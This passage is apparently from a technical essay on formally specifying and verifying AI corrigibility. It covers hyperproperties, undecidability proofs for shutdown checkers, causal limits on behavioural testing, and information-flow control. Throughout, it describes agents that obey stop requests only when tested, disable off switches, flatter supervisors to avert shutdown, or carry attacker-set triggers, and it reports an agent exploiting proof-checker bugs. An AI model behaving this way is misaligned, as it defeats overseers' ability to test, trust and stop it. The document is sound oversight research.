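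Generalised noninterference is a weak guarantee because it requires only that outcomes be possible, however unlikely they are. Suppose that an agent obeys 99% of stop requests in tests and 1% outside them. It satisfies the requirement because it can obey or disobey in either setting. If a developer then makes the agent always take its likelier action, it will always stop in tests and never outside them. This violates the requirement, even though the change only removed possible runs. Clarkson and Schneider make the same point with a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit at random, and a version of it that always outputs the secret bit. Trace properties and observational determinism don't have this problem, because if a set of runs satisfies one of them, so does every subset.

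### Three specifications for an agent

**Test independence** means that the agent's conduct does not depend on a test flag, an input that says whether the agent is in a test. Let *a* be the agent's action at a given step and *x* everything that the agent observes except the flag. The requirement is

$$\forall \pi.\ \forall \pi'.\quad (a_\pi = a_{\pi'})\ \mathrm{W}\ (x_\pi \neq x_{\pi'}).$$

The symbol W is a weak form of "until". The formula means that, for any two runs, the agent acts identically in both until something other than the flag differs, and forever if nothing else does.

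The simpler formula "if *x* is the same throughout, the actions are the same throughout" misses some violations because an agent's actions affect what it sees next. If the agent deletes an extra email at step 3 because the flag is off, its inbox looks different at step 4. The "if" part is then false, so this pair of runs satisfies the simpler formula, but it violates the formula with W at step 3.

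**Request independence** means that conduct before a shutdown request does not depend on whether the request will come. An agent can't see the future, so this only has content if the agent may receive hints, such as an email about plans to switch it off tonight. Let *y* be everything the agent observes except such hints, and let *r* mean that a request has arrived:

$$\forall \pi.\ \forall \pi'.\quad (a_\pi = a_{\pi'})\ \mathrm{W}\ (r_\pi \vee r_{\pi'} \vee y_\pi \neq y_{\pi'}).$$

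Request independence requires the agent to act identically in both runs until a request arrives in either one, or until something other than the hints differs. The agent from the earlier example, with a 10-point task and no reward for shutting down, violates this condition. It works on the task if it learns that the programmers have gone home, but gives up a point to prevent the button press if it learns that they may press it, so its conduct differs before any request has arrived. But an agent that disables the button in every run satisfies the formula.

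**Preserved access** closes that gap by comparing the agent with an idle one. It requires that the chance of a request succeeding be no lower than if the agent had done nothing. Suppose that each environment *e* in the class *E* contains a person who tries to stop the agent at a set time, and count a success if the request gets through and the agent has halted within ten steps. The requirement on policy *p* is

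$$\Pr\nolimits_{e,\,p}(\text{success})\ \geq\ \Pr\nolimits_{e,\,\text{idle}}(\text{success})\quad\text{for every } e \text{ in } E,$$

where the idle policy does nothing until a request arrives and then halts.

For example, suppose the stop message travels through the same mail server the agent is working on. With an idle agent, the message arrives in time in 95% of runs. A busy agent that sends thousands of deletions slows the server down, and the rate drops to 80%. The busy agent halts whenever a message reaches it, so no run shows disobedience, but it violates preserved access. The requirement sets no upper limit on a request's chance of success, so it allows the agent to raise that chance. It also allows an agent to watch the mail server fail without repairing it, since an idle agent would do the same.

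Nayebi's switch-access score measures a similar quantity, but uses the agent's own prediction. Preserved access is a requirement on the actual chances, so an agent with wrong predictions can violate it.

### Running two copies side by side

Test independence is easy to check for a small agent. Suppose the toy agent's three features are a request, a large inbox and a test flag. Its rule is to stop when there is a request, except when the inbox is large and the flag is off. The check gives two copies of the agent the same request and inbox features, but turns the flag off for one copy and on for the other.

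| Request | Large inbox | Flag off | Flag on |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | continue | continue |
| no | yes | continue | continue |
| yes | no | stop | stop |
| yes | yes | **continue** | **stop** |

The bottom row is a counterexample to test independence. A tester who only ran the agent with the flag on would have seen it behave correctly in all four cases.

This technique is called *self-composition*. The two copies form one larger system, and "both copies take the same action" is a requirement on single runs of that system. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty *k-safety* if every violation can be shown with at most *k* runs, each observed for a finite time. They prove that any such requirement on a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of *k* copies running together, so the standard methods for proving safety apply.

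An agent can pass the check without being corrigible. Of the 256 policies for this toy agent, 16 satisfy test independence, including the one that never stops. Only 4 of the 16 also stop at every request, and only 1 of those also continues whenever there is no request. Test independence supplements condition 1 because it means that test results also apply when the flag is off.

Comparing copies also has the problem of size. With 30 features there are about 537 million pairs to compare, which takes about six days at a thousand pairs a second. If the agent has memory, pairs of internal states must be compared too, and 1,000 states make a million pairs. As before, the alternative is to reason about the rule. If the program never reads the flag, the two copies behave identically whatever the other features are.

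### What test runs can refute

For a deterministic agent, which always acts the same way in the same situation, two runs are enough to refute observational determinism, test independence or request independence. Passed comparisons prove one of these properties only if they cover every case.

No finite set of runs can refute generalised noninterference. The formula requires a third run to exist, and a run that testers haven't seen may just be rare. Clarkson and Schneider prove that any finite set of observations is compatible with some system that satisfies the requirement. To find a violation, one has to know all the runs the system can produce, which usually requires a model of it.

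Preserved access is about probabilities, so no finite set of runs can contradict it, but a large enough sample can make it very implausible. The same is true of test independence for language models, whose output is partly random. For them, the sensible version requires each action to have the same probability whether the flag is on or off. If an agent stops in 90 of 100 runs with the flag on and in 60 of 100 with it off, chance is a very unlikely explanation. But for a single situation, it takes about 8,000 runs on each side to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between 95% and 94%.

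*Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) applies this idea to security tests of agents. It requires *decision noninterference*, meaning that the distribution of verdicts must not depend on background state unrelated to the agent, the attack or the defence. On a deterministic server, two runs with different states can expose a violation. On other servers, the method compares outcome frequencies over repeated runs. It also compares runs with the same state to measure how much verdicts ordinarily vary, so that a tester does not mistake this variation for an effect of the state.

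Pairs of runs are most informative when the tester can edit the world exactly. *EviCraft* (2026) includes a test of whether the tools of an agent in the video game Minecraft reveal facts that the agent has never observed. The test runs the same fixed script in two worlds that differ only in which of two sites has ore sealed behind a wall. Tools that rely only on what the agent has seen must act identically in both. With one version of the tools, the script mined the sealed ore, so those tools were using hidden facts. Because the script is fixed, the result does not show how a language model would use the tools.

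### What tools and theory allow

If a system has finitely many states, software can in principle decide whether it satisfies a given HyperLTL formula. Clarkson and colleagues show that the difficulty depends mainly on how the quantifiers alternate. The memory needed grows with the logarithm of the number of states for formulas that use only "for all", such as observational determinism. Adding "there exists" after "for all", as in generalised noninterference, can make the problem much harder. Their prototype checked both formulas on models of up to 10 states in about 10 seconds or less, but could not handle models of around 1,000 states.

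Later work has found less demanding methods. *Non-Deterministic Planning for Hyperproperty Verification* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2024) uses software built for planning problems. To refute observational determinism, the planner controls two runs at once and searches for moves that lead to different outputs. Any plan it finds gives a pair of runs that violates the property. For formulas with "there exists", a successful plan proves that the system satisfies the formula, but the method can fail to find a plan even when the system does satisfy it. In the talk *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)*, the computer scientist Fred Schneider also described how self-composition lets engineers check hyperproperties with tools they already use on high-level designs of industrial systems.

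The logic in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) comes closer to the language of dispositions by combining time and knowledge with David Lewis's counterfactuals. To evaluate "if a request had come now, the agent would have stopped", one takes the runs in which a request comes now and checks whether the agent stops in those most similar to the actual run. The basic operator is for what *might* have happened, so one expresses *would* by denying that the agent might have carried on. The user must supply the measure of similarity. In the paper's main example, run A is at least as close to the actual run as run B if B differs from the actual run in every respect that A does.

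In that example, a woman applies for an IT job through a hiring system when the recruiter wants a woman for sales. She would have received an offer if she had applied for sales. If she can see the recruiter's preferences afterwards, she knows this. Otherwise she knows only that she should have done something differently. For corrigibility, the corresponding specification would be that the supervisor always knows the agent would stop if she asked. Finkbeiner and Siber show that checking such formulas is decidable for finite-state systems.

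*HyperATL* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2023) illustrates a further weakness of generalised noninterference with a system that passes each secret number to one of two subprograms. One leaks if the number is odd, the other if it is even. The system satisfies the formula because the third run is chosen with knowledge of all the future numbers and can always use the safe subprogram. The real scheduler doesn't know the next number, so it can't avoid leaks. The paper's logic, HyperATL$^*$, can require that the scheduler have a strategy that works without knowing the future. Checking is again decidable for finite models, but the computation required grows doubly exponentially with each such requirement.

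Preserved access compares probabilities under two policies. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2020) expresses comparisons of this kind in a logic called PHL. For example, to check whether entering the opposite lane when a car is approaching makes an accident more likely, it compares two policies that differ only in that manoeuvre. Checking PHL formulas is undecidable in general, because the formulas can range over all policies, including those with unlimited memory. But if the agent, the idle policy and the environment are fixed and have finitely many states, both probabilities can be computed. For some formulas with unknown policies, the paper gives one procedure that can prove them and another that can refute them.

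These results all require a finite model of the system, and no general method can confirm either the presence or the absence of leaks in arbitrary programs. Nobody has a finite model of a language-model agent that is both small enough to check and accurate enough to trust. Verifying preserved access also requires a model of the people and networks around the agent.

### Information-flow control for language-model agents

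Engineers can avoid modelling the language model by controlling what its output may affect. *Information-flow control* labels data and restricts where the labelled data can go. Confidentiality labels keep secrets from reaching the wrong people, and integrity labels keep untrustworthy data from influencing important actions (*SPA*, 2026). In FIDES, the system from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), the label on the model's context combines the labels of everything the model has read. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses a similar rule, in which a model that reads untrusted data drops to the privilege level of the data's source.

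These systems mainly guard against malicious instructions hidden in emails or web pages, but the method also suits shutdown. Software around the model could use integrity labels to prevent text from a file from counting as an authorised request, which would block fake requests like the ones Biyani and colleagues planted. The software could also respond to a genuine request by ending the process itself, whatever the model outputs.

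That would ensure condition 1 but not condition 2, because an agent that always obeys a signal can still disable the signal's source, as Hudson's hard-coded agents often did. The labels would also have to keep the agent's tools away from everything the request depends on, including the mail server.

The guarantees differ in strength. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a noninterference theorem for every agent that can be written in a small formal programming language. The theorem covers probabilities but ignores what an observer could learn from whether the program finishes. The paper argues that FIDES has a weaker confidentiality guarantee because it tracks where data goes but ignores how data affects which instructions run. A check of test independence has to catch this second kind of influence, because an agent with the rule "halt if the test flag is on" copies nothing from the flag,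 yet the flag determines what it does.

### Objections

The most serious objection is that real agents don't have a test flag and work out from the whole situation whether they are being tested. *Trilemma* (2026), which studies how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and completing a task, labels evaluation awareness from the agents' reasoning. An agent counts as aware if, for example, it calls the situation a test, mentions a grader, or treats the company or the deadline as invented. An agent that only describes itself as an assistant does not count, because every employee in the test's fictional company has an assistant. So even a judge who can read the agent's reasoning has to interpret each remark in context.

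Suppose an agent treats any inbox with fewer than 100 messages as a test and obeys stop requests only there. Switching a flag has no effect on it, so it satisfies test independence. But it would have obeyed Yue in her toy inbox and ignored her in the real one. Testers could also vary the size of the inbox, but an agent has good reasons to treat large inboxes differently, for example by working in batches. Testers would then have to decide which differences in conduct are acceptable, and that can't be settled by a formula. They can, however, change particular signs of a test, one at a time or together, and compare only whether the agent stops. A difference would be strong evidence against the agent. Finding none would be evidence only about the signs they changed.

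Another objection is that noninterference is too strong, since a corrigible agent has to respond to a request. Security researchers met the same problem with login screens, which have to reveal whether a password was correct. Clarkson and colleagues use a formula that requires equal outputs only from pairs of runs in which the passwords are both right or both wrong. Similarly, test independence compares runs with the same requests, which leaves the agent free to respond to them. Clarkson and colleagues also show how to limit the amount of information that gets through. A limit of one bit means that no three runs with the same public inputs may all have different outputs. That is enough to let an agent either carry on or stop at a given moment.

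Request independence is harder to repair. A construction agent that hears it will be switched off at noon should lower its loads before then, but the formula forbids this because the agent would act differently without the hint. The formula could exempt a list of safe preparations, but someone has to write the list, and an entry such as "securing the site" could also cover actions that delay the shutdown.

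The third problem is that people's wishes depend on what the agent does. Suppose a supervisor would stop the agent with probability 0.3 after a frank progress report and 0.1 after a flattering one. The flattering report prevents some requests, but a frank report about better work could lower the probability equally. The two cases differ in whether the supervisor would still want to continue if she knew the facts, and the runs may not show this. Preserved access assumes that she tries to stop the agent at a set time, so it would not detect this kind of manipulation. Finkbeiner and Siber's similarity measure could include assumptions about how she would react to better information, which amount to a causal model of her. A proof that used the measure would be only as reliable as those assumptions.

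## The view that no general checker can exist

The methods so far all start from something the verifier knows about a particular agent, such as its objective or a finite model of its states. A general checker would not need that knowledge. It would take any agent and any environment, written as programs, and always answer correctly whether the agent ever violates corrigibility in that environment. Nayebi proves that no such checker can exist.

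Some researchers draw sweeping conclusions from impossibility results. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that people can't fully control advanced AI. He deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself, and says that for risks to human existence "there is no such thing as partial safety". He also grants that a fixed tic-tac-toe program can be verified from its source code. Most of the disagreement is about systems between these two cases.

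### From the halting problem to corrigibility

Nayebi's proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually finish or run forever. Suppose a program *D* could do this. Someone could then write a program *G* that takes the text of any program and uses *D* to check whether that program finishes when given its own text. *G* then runs forever if *D* outputs yes, and finishes if *D* outputs no. When *G* is given its own text, *D*'s output about it is wrong either way, so *D* cannot exist.

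Proposition 4 in Nayebi's paper extends this to corrigibility with a *reduction*, a mechanical way of turning one question into another. For any program *P*, one can build an agent that simulates *P* internally and does nothing else while *P* runs. If *P* ever finishes, the agent takes one forbidden action, such as disabling its off switch. In an environment where nothing happens, this agent eventually violates corrigibility if and only if *P* finishes. A general checker for corrigibility would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

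This proof is not specific to corrigibility. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, uses the same construction for any forbidden operation and credits it to Alfonseca and colleagues (2021). He also gives a short example, a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Mathematicians have found none below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture. A checker that correctly cleared this program would settle the conjecture.

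The difficulty can also come from the environment. A simple agent could obey stop requests until an email with the subject "done" arrives, and ignore them afterwards. Suppose the environment runs *P*, sends that email when *P* finishes, and then sends a stop request. The agent disobeys in this environment if and only if *P* finishes, so a checker would again have to determine whether *P* finishes. Restricting the checker to simple agents therefore isn't enough if their environments can contain arbitrary programs.

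Better search methods don't remove the limit. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, consider a checker in which a trained model proposes possible violations, software tests each proposal, and the search stops after a fixed budget. Every violation it reports is real, but Kang and Kim prove that it finds none in infinitely many unsafe programs, however good the model is. Randomness doesn't help either. Pérez-Acle shows that a randomized checker that was right with probability at least 2/3 on every program could be turned into one that is always right.

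### Which answers can be confirmed

For some undecidable questions, one of the two answers can still be confirmed. If a deterministic agent will ever disable its off switch, anyone who runs it for long enough will see this happen, but no amount of running can show that it never will. Logicians use Σ₁ for statements that a checkable event happens at some step, such as "this agent violates corrigibility", and Π₁ for statements that a checkable condition holds at every step, such as "this agent never violates corrigibility".

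Nayebi's Corollary 1 is about whether a more powerful overseer would help. It models an oversight method, such as a debate between two AI systems in front of a judge, as an *oracle*, a source of answers that programs can consult. The corollary is correct when the agents can consult the same oracle, because the reduction still works, so no program with access to that oracle can decide whether an arbitrary agent ever violates corrigibility.

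The set of violating agents is at level Σ_{k+1} of the hierarchy, where *k* measures how powerful the oracle is, and not at Π_{k+1} as the corollary states. In the proof, "there is no violation" is expressed as "for every length *t*, no possible run of length *t* contains a violation". This puts the complying agents at Π_{k+1} and therefore the violating agents at Σ_{k+1}. The difference matters most when there is no oracle and *k* is 0. If the violating set were both Σ₁ and Π₁, one could search for evidence of a violation and evidence of compliance at the same time, and one of the searches would always succeed. That would decide whether an agent violates, which Proposition 4 rules out. Pérez-Acle also classifies the set of programs that ever perform a forbidden operation as Σ₁. With the level corrected, the result is that overseers can confirm violations but not compliance.

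Pérez-Acle asks this about several kinds of rule. In his setting, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether to run it. Every verdict has to come with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. He considers three rules:

- **Prohibition**: the program never performs a forbidden operation.
- **Confidentiality**: the program publishes the same output whichever value a secret bit has.
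- **Responsiveness**: the program eventually answers every input.

A gatekeeper can confirm every violation of the prohibition by running the program, but no method can confirm compliance for every program that complies. For confidentiality and responsiveness, no method can confirm all violations or all cases of compliance.

Confidentiality is harder because the observer in this model has no clock. If one copy of the program has published something and the other hasn't, the second copy may be leaking the secret by staying silent, or it may just be slow. The formula for test independence in the previous section avoids this problem by comparing the two copies step by step. A slow copy then counts as different, so two runs can refute the formula.

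Pérez-Acle also proves that a rule about visible behaviour can be confirmed exactly when a finite record is enough to establish compliance, whatever the program does later. So for every rule about visible behaviour, either compliance or violation can't be confirmed. A program that runs forever without doing anything visible must either comply with the rule or violate it, and an observer can never tell it apart from a program that is about to act. Pérez-Acle recommends rules that a program satisfies by visibly doing something, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. For a corrigible agent, such a rule could require it to confirm that it can receive stop requests before it first changes any file. An operator can see when the agent has done so, but this rule is weaker than the one she cares about, because the agent may still ignore the requests it receives.

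### Stopping within ten steps and stopping eventually

These results affect how to word condition 1. "The agent halts within ten steps of any request" is a prohibition, since it forbids the agent from still running at the eleventh step, so one recorded run can refute it. "The agent eventually halts after any request" is like responsiveness, because an agent still running after a thousand steps may stop at the next one.

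Two agents adapted from Pérez-Acle's proof show that when the rule is that an agent must eventually obey a request, no method can confirm every violation or every case of compliance. The first agent finishes running a program *P* before it obeys. It violates the rule exactly if *P* runs forever, so a method that confirmed every violation would also identify every program that runs forever, which no method can do. When the second agent receives a request at step *n*, it runs *P* for *n* steps, then ignores the request if *P* has finished and obeys if it hasn't. This agent obeys every request exactly if *P* runs forever, so no method can confirm every case of compliance either.

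| Requirement | Can a violation be confirmed? | Can compliance be confirmed? |
|---|---|---|
| Halts within ten steps of any request | Yes | No |
| Eventually halts after any request | No | No |
| Eventually halts after one request that has already arrived | No | Yes |

The agent that finishes its calculation first is plausible. The construction agent also needs time to make its cranes safe before it stops, and the amount depends on the site. If the specification lets it take as long as it needs, nobody can show that it has taken too long. A deadline, even a generous one, makes every violation detectable. But if it is too short for some site, the agent has to drop something or miss the deadline.

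### What a time limit changes

If a rule covers only the first *T* steps, a checker can run the agent for *T* steps and see whether it follows the rule. This limit makes each of Pérez-Acle's three rules decidable, though responsiveness also requires a limit on the number of inputs. The remaining question is whether a checker could get the answer faster by reading the code.

He proves that no checker can do this for every program. Given any checker, one can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code. If the checker outputs "permitted" before the time is up, the program performs the forbidden operation, and if it outputs "forbidden", the program does nothing. A checker that is always right therefore has to take *T* steps on this program, up to a constant factor. The program is short because its length grows only with the logarithm of *T*.

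Pérez-Acle also ran this construction against eight checkers, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the checker that simulated the program for the full time was right about the program written against it. The other seven failed at every time limit, including one that simulated half the steps, one that searched the code for the forbidden operation, and one that tossed a coin.

A similar limit applies to memory. A checker that is always right about programs with *m* bits of memory needs at least roughly *m* bits itself. So an overseer with much less memory than the agents it checks will be wrong about some of them or have to decline to answer. These limits apply to the worst case, and a fast checker can still be right about almost every program it is given.

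### Nayebi's finite horizon

Nayebi responds to his own impossibility theorem by having the verifier look ahead only a fixed horizon of *H* steps. According to his Proposition 5, a randomised program can then efficiently decide whether a given agent is safe in a given environment. He calls this the "decidable island" and suggests that it covers horizons of thousands of tokens (pieces of text), as in current tests where people try to provoke unsafe behaviour.

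The proposition defines an agent as safe if its probability of violating corrigibility within *H* steps is exactly zero. The procedure in the proof runs the agent many times, records whether each run contained a violation, adds random noise to protect private data, and averages the results. It classifies the agent as safe if the average is below 1/4.

An agent that ignores one stop request in ten will have an average close to 0.1, so it passes. More runs would only bring the average closer to 0.1, so the procedure doesn't decide the question in the proposition. The error bound in the proof is also too loose, because it guarantees only that the average is within 1/2 of the true probability. An agent that violates corrigibility in 70% of runs could therefore score 0.2 and pass, and an agent that never violates it could score 0.4 and fail.

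A tighter error bound would solve the last problem, but probably no efficient method can test for exactly zero. The following argument for this is the present author's own and is not in Nayebi's paper. Take a logical formula with yes-or-no variables, for example

$$(a \text{ or } b)\ \text{and}\ (\text{not } a \text{ or } c)\ \text{and}\ (\text{not } b \text{ or not } c).$$

When a stop request arrives, the agent tosses a coin to set each variable. If the values make the formula true, the agent ignores the request. Otherwise, it stops. Two of the eight outcomes make this formula true, so the agent disobeys with probability 1/4. For any formula, this probability is zero if and only if no values make the formula true. The agent needs only a few steps per variable, so its run fits within a short horizon.

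An efficient test for whether the agent's chance of disobeying is exactly zero could therefore tell whether any given formula can be made true. This is the satisfiability problem, and computer scientists widely believe that no efficient program solves it, with or without randomness. If a formula has 100 variables and only one combination of values makes it true, the agent disobeys about once in 10³⁰ runs, so testers will almost certainly never see it.

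If the agent tosses coins, the failure is too rare to worry about. But if it reads the 100 values from a file or an email, an attacker who knows the right combination can make it ignore stop requests at will, and random tests will still miss the flaw.

Proposition 5 can be repaired by weakening the requirement on the procedure. It would only have to pass agents that never violate corrigibility and fail those that violate it in more than, say, 1% of runs, and it could give either answer for agents in between. Sampling can do this efficiently. The result is then a statement about the probability of violations in one chosen environment, which testing already provides.

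Nayebi also concludes that an auditor could run this check without seeing a company's model weights. In his proof, however, the company sends the auditor nothing and she reruns the test herself, so she must already have the agent.

### Real machines are finite

One objection to the impossibility results is that they apply only to programs with unlimited memory and time. A neural network with fixed weights and a maximum input length is a finite function. It has finitely many possible inputs, so a long enough check would determine whether it ever ignores a request. Melo and colleagues (2025) use this in their work on machines that are sure to halt. According to Pérez-Acle, they study restricted architectures with fixed-length inputs, for which exact evaluation is possible.

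The objection is correct, but checking every input takes too long, as it did for the toy agent. At one second per situation, which is plausible for a call to a language model, checking even 40 features (about 1.1 trillion situations) would take about 35,000 years. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens.

Besides running its network, an agent like OpenClaw can write files, run programs and read the results later, so agent and computer together can run any program that fits in the computer's memory. Kang and Kim point out that a machine with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, which makes its safety decidable in principle but not in practice. Pérez-Acle's time limit theorem shows that a checker that is always right about programs with *m* bits of memory needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps on some of them. So correct checkers do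 exist for real machines, because their memory is finite, but this doesn't provide one that anyone could run.

### Most programs are not written to fool a checker

The programs in these proofs are built to be hard to check, and ordinary programs may be much easier. To test this, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple simulated computer, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. He compared short test runs with the programs' true behaviour, leaving out programs whose behaviour he could not establish. Only 1.6% of the programs performed the forbidden operation, and most of those did so within the first few steps.

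An 8-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but 30.2% of those with 24. A 32-step test missed at most 0.2% at any program length, and a 128-step test missed none. The number of steps needed grew with program length, so no fixed test is long enough for programs of every length. But a fairly short test was almost always right for these programs.

Up to 0.37% of the programs that complied with the confidentiality rule failed the test however long it ran. All those that Pérez-Acle examined published the same endless sequence whatever the secret bit was, but at a speed that depended on the bit, so one copy was ahead of the other whenever the test stopped.

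These simulations are good evidence that the proofs' hard cases are rare among random programs. They are weaker evidence about AI agents, because developers don't pick agents at random. They train agents and discard those that fail tests, so the remaining faults will tend to be ones the tests don't trigger. Nayebi's theorem also covers agents that an attacker has modified, and an attacker has good reason to build a hard case. Testing may not expose such a case. Pérez-Acle's Goldbach program passed every test he ran, up to a million steps.

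### Designers can choose what to build

The best reply is that nobody has to check arbitrary agents. Undecidability doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. Kang and Kim describe the usual form of such a proof, which relies on an *invariant*, a property that holds when the program starts, that every step preserves, and that rules out a violation. The proof covers runs of any length without tracing them.

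For example, suppose a language model runs inside a simple loop. The loop checks for an authorised request to halt, lets the model take at most five steps, cuts it off, and checks again. If there is a request, the loop halts the agent in two steps. The invariant is that at most five steps have passed since the last check. It holds at the start, and the loop preserves it by cutting the model off. A request therefore waits at most five steps, and the agent halts within seven. The proof doesn't depend on the model's output, so it holds for any model.

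As with the labels in the previous section, this works only if the model's actions can't change the loop or block the request. This is much harder to prove for an agent that can run commands on the computer running the loop. Kang and Kim make this point about sandboxes, which control only the routes out that pass through them.

In general, such designs provide what Pérez-Acle calls a *separator*, a set that contains every program the gatekeeper must admit and none that it must refuse. Programs that are safe but not required can fall on either side, so the gatekeeper doesn't have to decide exactly which programs are safe. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can meet its obligations if and only if a decidable separator exists. If the gatekeeper is allowed never to reach a verdict on some programs, a separator whose members can be confirmed is enough. For the toy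 agent, one separator is the set of all programs whose first line is "if the first feature is yes, stop". Anyone can check the first line, and every program in the set satisfies condition 1.

This matters for condition 4, which requires a corrigible agent to create only helpers that obey shutdown requests. Like the gatekeeper, an agent that creates helpers can't judge arbitrary programs correctly. It could instead launch only helpers that run inside the loop described above. Nayebi's design similarly requires every helper to inherit the five heads unchanged.

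Nayebi nevertheless thinks people are unlikely to restrict the class of agents they build. Engineers already impose such restrictions in some other fields. The Linux operating system can run small extension programs in its core through a technology called eBPF, whose verifier admits only programs it can prove safe and so rejects some safe ones. Ethereum, a blockchain platform, limits the computation each transaction can use. But these systems handle small programs with narrow tasks, and their users accept that the checker will sometimes refuse a good program.

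The share of safe programs lost to such refusals can grow quickly with program size. In one of Pérez-Acle's exhaustive comparisons, the simplest separator rejected any program that contained the forbidden operation. It admitted 71.9% of the safe programs with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. For an agent that tidies an inbox, banning every program that can delete an email would exclude the useful ones. Banning only unapproved deletions would keep them, but the checker would then have to establish that approval always comes first.

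A proof about a restricted design also depends on assumptions that it doesn't establish. Kang and Kim list four: the software that checks the proof must be sound, the underlying axioms must be consistent, the definition of a violation must capture what people mean by safety, and the model of the program must match the deployed system. Even Lean, a widely used proof checker, has had errors. Its developers recently fixed three that AI-driven testing had found, and an OpenAI agent had used one of them to get two proofs of a false statement accepted. For an agent that stops on request, the weakest assumption is likely to be the match with the deployed system, because the proof covers the loop and the request channel only as they were when they were modelled.

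## The view that behaviour cannot reveal the disposition behind it

A proof about the software around an agent covers only what that software controls. For everything else, operators rely on the agent's past behaviour. Sceptics hold that any record of behaviour, however long, fits many different dispositions. They draw on a theorem about cause and effect, and on the fact that AI systems can often tell when they are being tested.

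### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels. Applied to shutdown requests, they look like this:

- Seeing: in the logs, how often did the agent stop after a polite request?
- Doing: how often would it stop if operators made every request polite?
- Imagining: the agent ignored this blunt request, but would it have obeyed a polite one?

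Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) states that a question at one level of the causal hierarchy can be answered only with information from that level or a higher one.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses a made-up medical example to show how much the answers at different levels can differ. Doctors give a drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure. Of the patients who take it, 74% survive, against 32% of those who don't. But if doctors gave the drug to everyone, only 25% would survive, and if they gave it to nobody, 40% would. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and harms the rest. Only resistant people develop high blood pressure in this example, so the doctors were mostly treating the right patients. A third-level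 question is how many of the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug. The answer is about 2%.

No experiment can check that last figure directly, because nobody can bring those patients back and treat them. Bareinboim and colleagues could calculate it only because they had written down the whole mechanism, which consists of background factors such as natural resistance, their probabilities, and a rule for how each other variable depends on the rest.

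The *causal hierarchy theorem* of Bareinboim and colleagues applies to investigators who don't know the mechanism they are studying. For almost every mechanism, there is another that gives the same results in every possible experiment but a different answer to some question about what would have happened. Similarly, observations alone almost never settle every question about the results of experiments. "Almost" means that a mechanism drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Exceptions do exist. For example, if one variable always copies another, experiments settle every counterfactual about the two. Bareinboim and colleagues also stress that the theorem doesn't rule out causal inference, since investigators who add assumptions about the mechanism can often predict experiments from observations, or answer counterfactual questions from experiments.

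### Two agents that no experiment can separate

Suppose that two agents each toss a fair coin whenever they receive a request to stop. The *steady agent* stops if the coin lands heads. The *switching agent* stops on heads if the request is blunt and on tails if it is polite.

| Coin | Request | Steady agent | Switching agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | blunt | stops | stops |
| heads | polite | stops | continues |
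| tails | blunt | continues | continues |
| tails | polite | continues | stops |

Testers who can't see the coin can't tell the two agents apart, however many trials they run, because both agents obey half of all blunt requests and half of all polite ones. Suppose a blunt request has failed, so the coin must have come up tails. The steady agent would have ignored a polite request too, but the switching agent would have obeyed it. Bareinboim and colleagues give a version of this example in which a patient takes a treatment and dies. Under one mechanism the patient would have died without the treatment too, and under the other they would have lived.

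An agent could also behave like the switching agent any share of the time and like the steady agent the rest of the time. Every experiment would still give 50%, so the results don't narrow down how often the wording decides the outcome.

Reliable agents leave much less room for uncertainty. If an agent obeys 95% of blunt requests and 95% of polite ones, the wording can make a difference on at most 10% of occasions, because on each of those occasions the agent would fail with one wording or the other. If it obeys 99.9% of each, the limit is 0.2%. So the theorem is no reason to doubt an agent that has obeyed nearly every request of both kinds, as long as the trials are representative.

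An operator can estimate how likely the next request is to work without the third level. She needs it to explain an accident, for example to find out whether different wording would have stopped Yue's agent. It also matters for conditions 2 and 3 of corrigibility (not preventing a request and not provoking one).

### Why more tests of the same kind don't help

Testers can vary a trial's wording but not the fact that it is a test, though they can try to hide that fact. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) builds a theorem on this problem.

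The view that behaviour cannot reveal the disposition behind it assumes that testers observe the agent in only a finite set of histories, where a history is everything that has passed between tester and agent up to a given point. It also assumes that the agent's conduct can depend on signs that it is being tested, and that there are two agents that act identically in all the tested histories but differently in others. Under these assumptions, the tests cannot determine which of the two agents the tester has.

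The proof writes out the probability of a recorded run. Let $o_i$ be the tester's input at step *i*, $a_i$ the agent's action, $h_{i-1}$ the history up to then, *z* the signs of testing, and $\pi$ the agent's policy. Then

$$P(\text{run}) = \sum_z P(z \mid \text{test}) \prod_i P(o_i \mid h_{i-1})\ \pi(a_i \mid h_{i-1}, o_i, z).$$

The tester's procedure fixes everything except $\pi$, and $\pi$ is the same for both agents throughout the tests. Any given set of results is therefore as likely from one agent as from the other. In statistical terms, the agent's disposition is not *identifiable*, meaning that no amount of such data would single it out. Testers can identify only a class of policies that behave the same way in the tests.

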